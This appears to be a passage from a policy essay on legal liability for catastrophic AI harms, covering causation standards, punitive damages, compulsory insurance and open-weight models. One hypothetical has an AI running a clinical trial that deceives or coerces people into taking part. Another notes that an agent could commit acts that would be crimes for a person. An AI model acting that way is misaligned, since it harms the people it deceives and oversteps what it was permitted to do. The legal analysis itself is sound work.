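Civil courts usually ask whether causation is more likely than not. If the families have only statistical evidence, they therefore win only if the model more than doubled the attackers' chance of success. Hong and colleagues' best estimate is that AI multiplied novices' success at laboratory tasks by 1.42. If that figure applied to attacks, the developer would pay for none of them, although 30 per cent of the successful attacks would have failed without its model. Conversation records could change the result in a particular case,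 for instance by showing that the model solved a problem that had held the group up for months. A legislature could also let courts award damages in proportion to the probability of causation, which would give the families in this example 30 per cent of their damages.

Strict liability does not solve this problem, because it removes only the need to prove fault. It would help more when an agent acts alone. Stanciuc notes that the main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to attribute to software. Stanciuc also quotes Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent could do what would be a crime for a person "and yet no one could be liable under current law". LawAI raised a similar concern about human criminals, telling senators in its earlier statement that existing law would do too little to deter malicious misuse.

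### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Weil would address uncollectable losses by making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, in smaller cases that reveal a risk of a much larger disaster.

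One of Weil's examples is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. The participants' injuries might be modest, but a more capable system that pursued its goals the same way could cause a catastrophe. Under Weil's proposal, the developer would pay for both the injuries and the larger risk it had taken. If a model merely miscalculated a dose, it might injure as many people, but the developer would owe no extra damages because the error wouldn't be evidence of that larger risk.

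In the example of the $100 billion company, the expected loss is $100 million a year and the owners bear $10 million of it, which leaves $90 million that nobody charges them for. Suppose related smaller incidents happen about once every two years and each does $5 million of harm. To make up the difference, the average punitive award would have to be

$90 million / 0.5 = $180 million.

The company could avoid these awards by preventing the small incidents. If the same precautions also prevented the catastrophe, the company would have about the right incentive to take them. Weil would therefore make the awards largest where precautions against small incidents do the most to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

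The main advantage of this method is that courts would collect the money while the company was solvent and the victims were alive. It also applies to harms below any threshold, whereas the Future of Life Institute's bill applies only after a disaster.

However, this calculation, like quantified harm thresholds, depends on unreliable probability estimates. The right award is $1.8 million if the annual chance of catastrophe is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, and $18 billion if it is 1 in 100. Expert witnesses could defend either estimate. The proposal also works only if small incidents happen before a catastrophe, and a terrorist group's first successful use of a model might be the catastrophe. Because the awards would give developers a new reason to conceal minor failures, they would work best alongside strict duties to report incidents.

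American courts have so far reserved punitive damages mainly for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Constitution limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be acceptable. The $180 million award is 36 times the $5 million harm. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case, a group that includes nearly everyone at risk from a future catastrophe. But in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. A statute with Weil's formula would give companies fair warning, but it might not survive a constitutional challenge.

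### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. Insurance gives victims a source of money beyond the company's own assets. It can also improve safety if insurers inspect developers and charge careful ones less. If everyone pays the same premium, insurance may reduce safety, because a company that has insured a loss has less reason to prevent it.

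The obvious objection is that nobody can insure a $1 trillion loss. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had about $715 billion in capital worldwide at the end of 2024, according to the broker Aon, and that capital also has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. The cover AI companies can buy is far smaller. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, which is 0.03 per cent of $1 trillion, and one person familiar with the policy said the actual amount was much lower.

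Insurers also have little past data for setting prices. One flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day, whereas car insurers can rely on crashes being spread out over time.

A legislature could still require partial cover, either $1 billion, to match the harm threshold in the state laws, or as much as the market would sell at a reasonable price, which is the rule for space launches. If the chance of a full $1 billion claim were 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected payout would be $1 million a year. Even if the premium were several times that, a company with more than $500 million in revenue could afford it. A $1 billion policy would help after a disaster near the threshold, but would cover only a thousandth of a $1 trillion loss.

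For the rest, Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government insure developers and charge each one a fee based on experts' estimates of its risk. In the running example, the fee would be $90 million a year, the same amount that Weil's punitive damages are meant to recover. The company would pay it even if no small incident ever happened, so the fee works better than punitive damages for dangers that give no warning. However, officials would have to argue over the risk estimates every year, whereas punitive damages would leave that to the courts after each incident.

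### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it where the developer can't see. The Future of Life Institute's bill would still make the developer strictly liable, for five years, for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model or a modified version caused. Opponents can fairly object that this makes a company pay for the conduct of people it can't stop and who may have paid it nothing. The bill would probably lead fewer companies to release their most capable models openly, a loss to researchers and small businesses.

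The best reply is that the developer did have a choice before release. If tests of the model without safeguards showed that it could help make a nerve agent, the developer could have kept it on its own servers. The liability would cost developers little for models that pose no such danger.

A developer's liability depends partly on how the law treats modifications to its model. The Future of Life Institute's *Product liability model bill* (2026) treats developers as manufacturers "except where a third party has substantially altered the model". If removing safeguards counted as a substantial alteration, this exception could excuse the developer from liability for the most predictable kind of misuse. The AI LEAD Act's exception for defective products is narrower, covering only harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification. If a criminal removed the safeguards but the model's knowledge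 of chemistry came from its original training, the modification would not be the sole cause of the harm.

A developer in another country might ignore an American judgment. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, but that agent may have no money to pay victims.

### Whether liability would stop useful models

Some critics of the AI LEAD Act argue that it could stifle innovation, while others find its standards too vague to be useful guidance, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. Strict liability raises greater concern about innovation because, as Ramakrishnan argues, a developer would pay for all the harm its model causes but receive only part of the benefit.

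Liability limited to catastrophes gives a developer little reason to withhold a valuable model that it considers very safe. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most that amount, so if the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, its expected loss is at most $10 million a year, which would hardly stop it from releasing the model. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is up to $1 billion a year, and the company should hesitate. A developer might still withhold a safe model if it expects courts to blame it for disasters it did not cause. That is a real possibility when causation is so hard to establish, and a good reason to define carefully what victims must prove.

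The larger problem is that liability deters rich companies more than poor ones. A start-up worth $1 billion that trained an equally dangerous model would have an expected loss of $100,000 a year, compared with $10 million for its larger rival. If safety measures cost each company $5 million a year, only the larger one would gain by paying for them. A liability law could push dangerous work towards small companies, as happened with long-term hazards to workers, unless it also required every frontier developer to carry insurance or hold enough assets before releasing a model.
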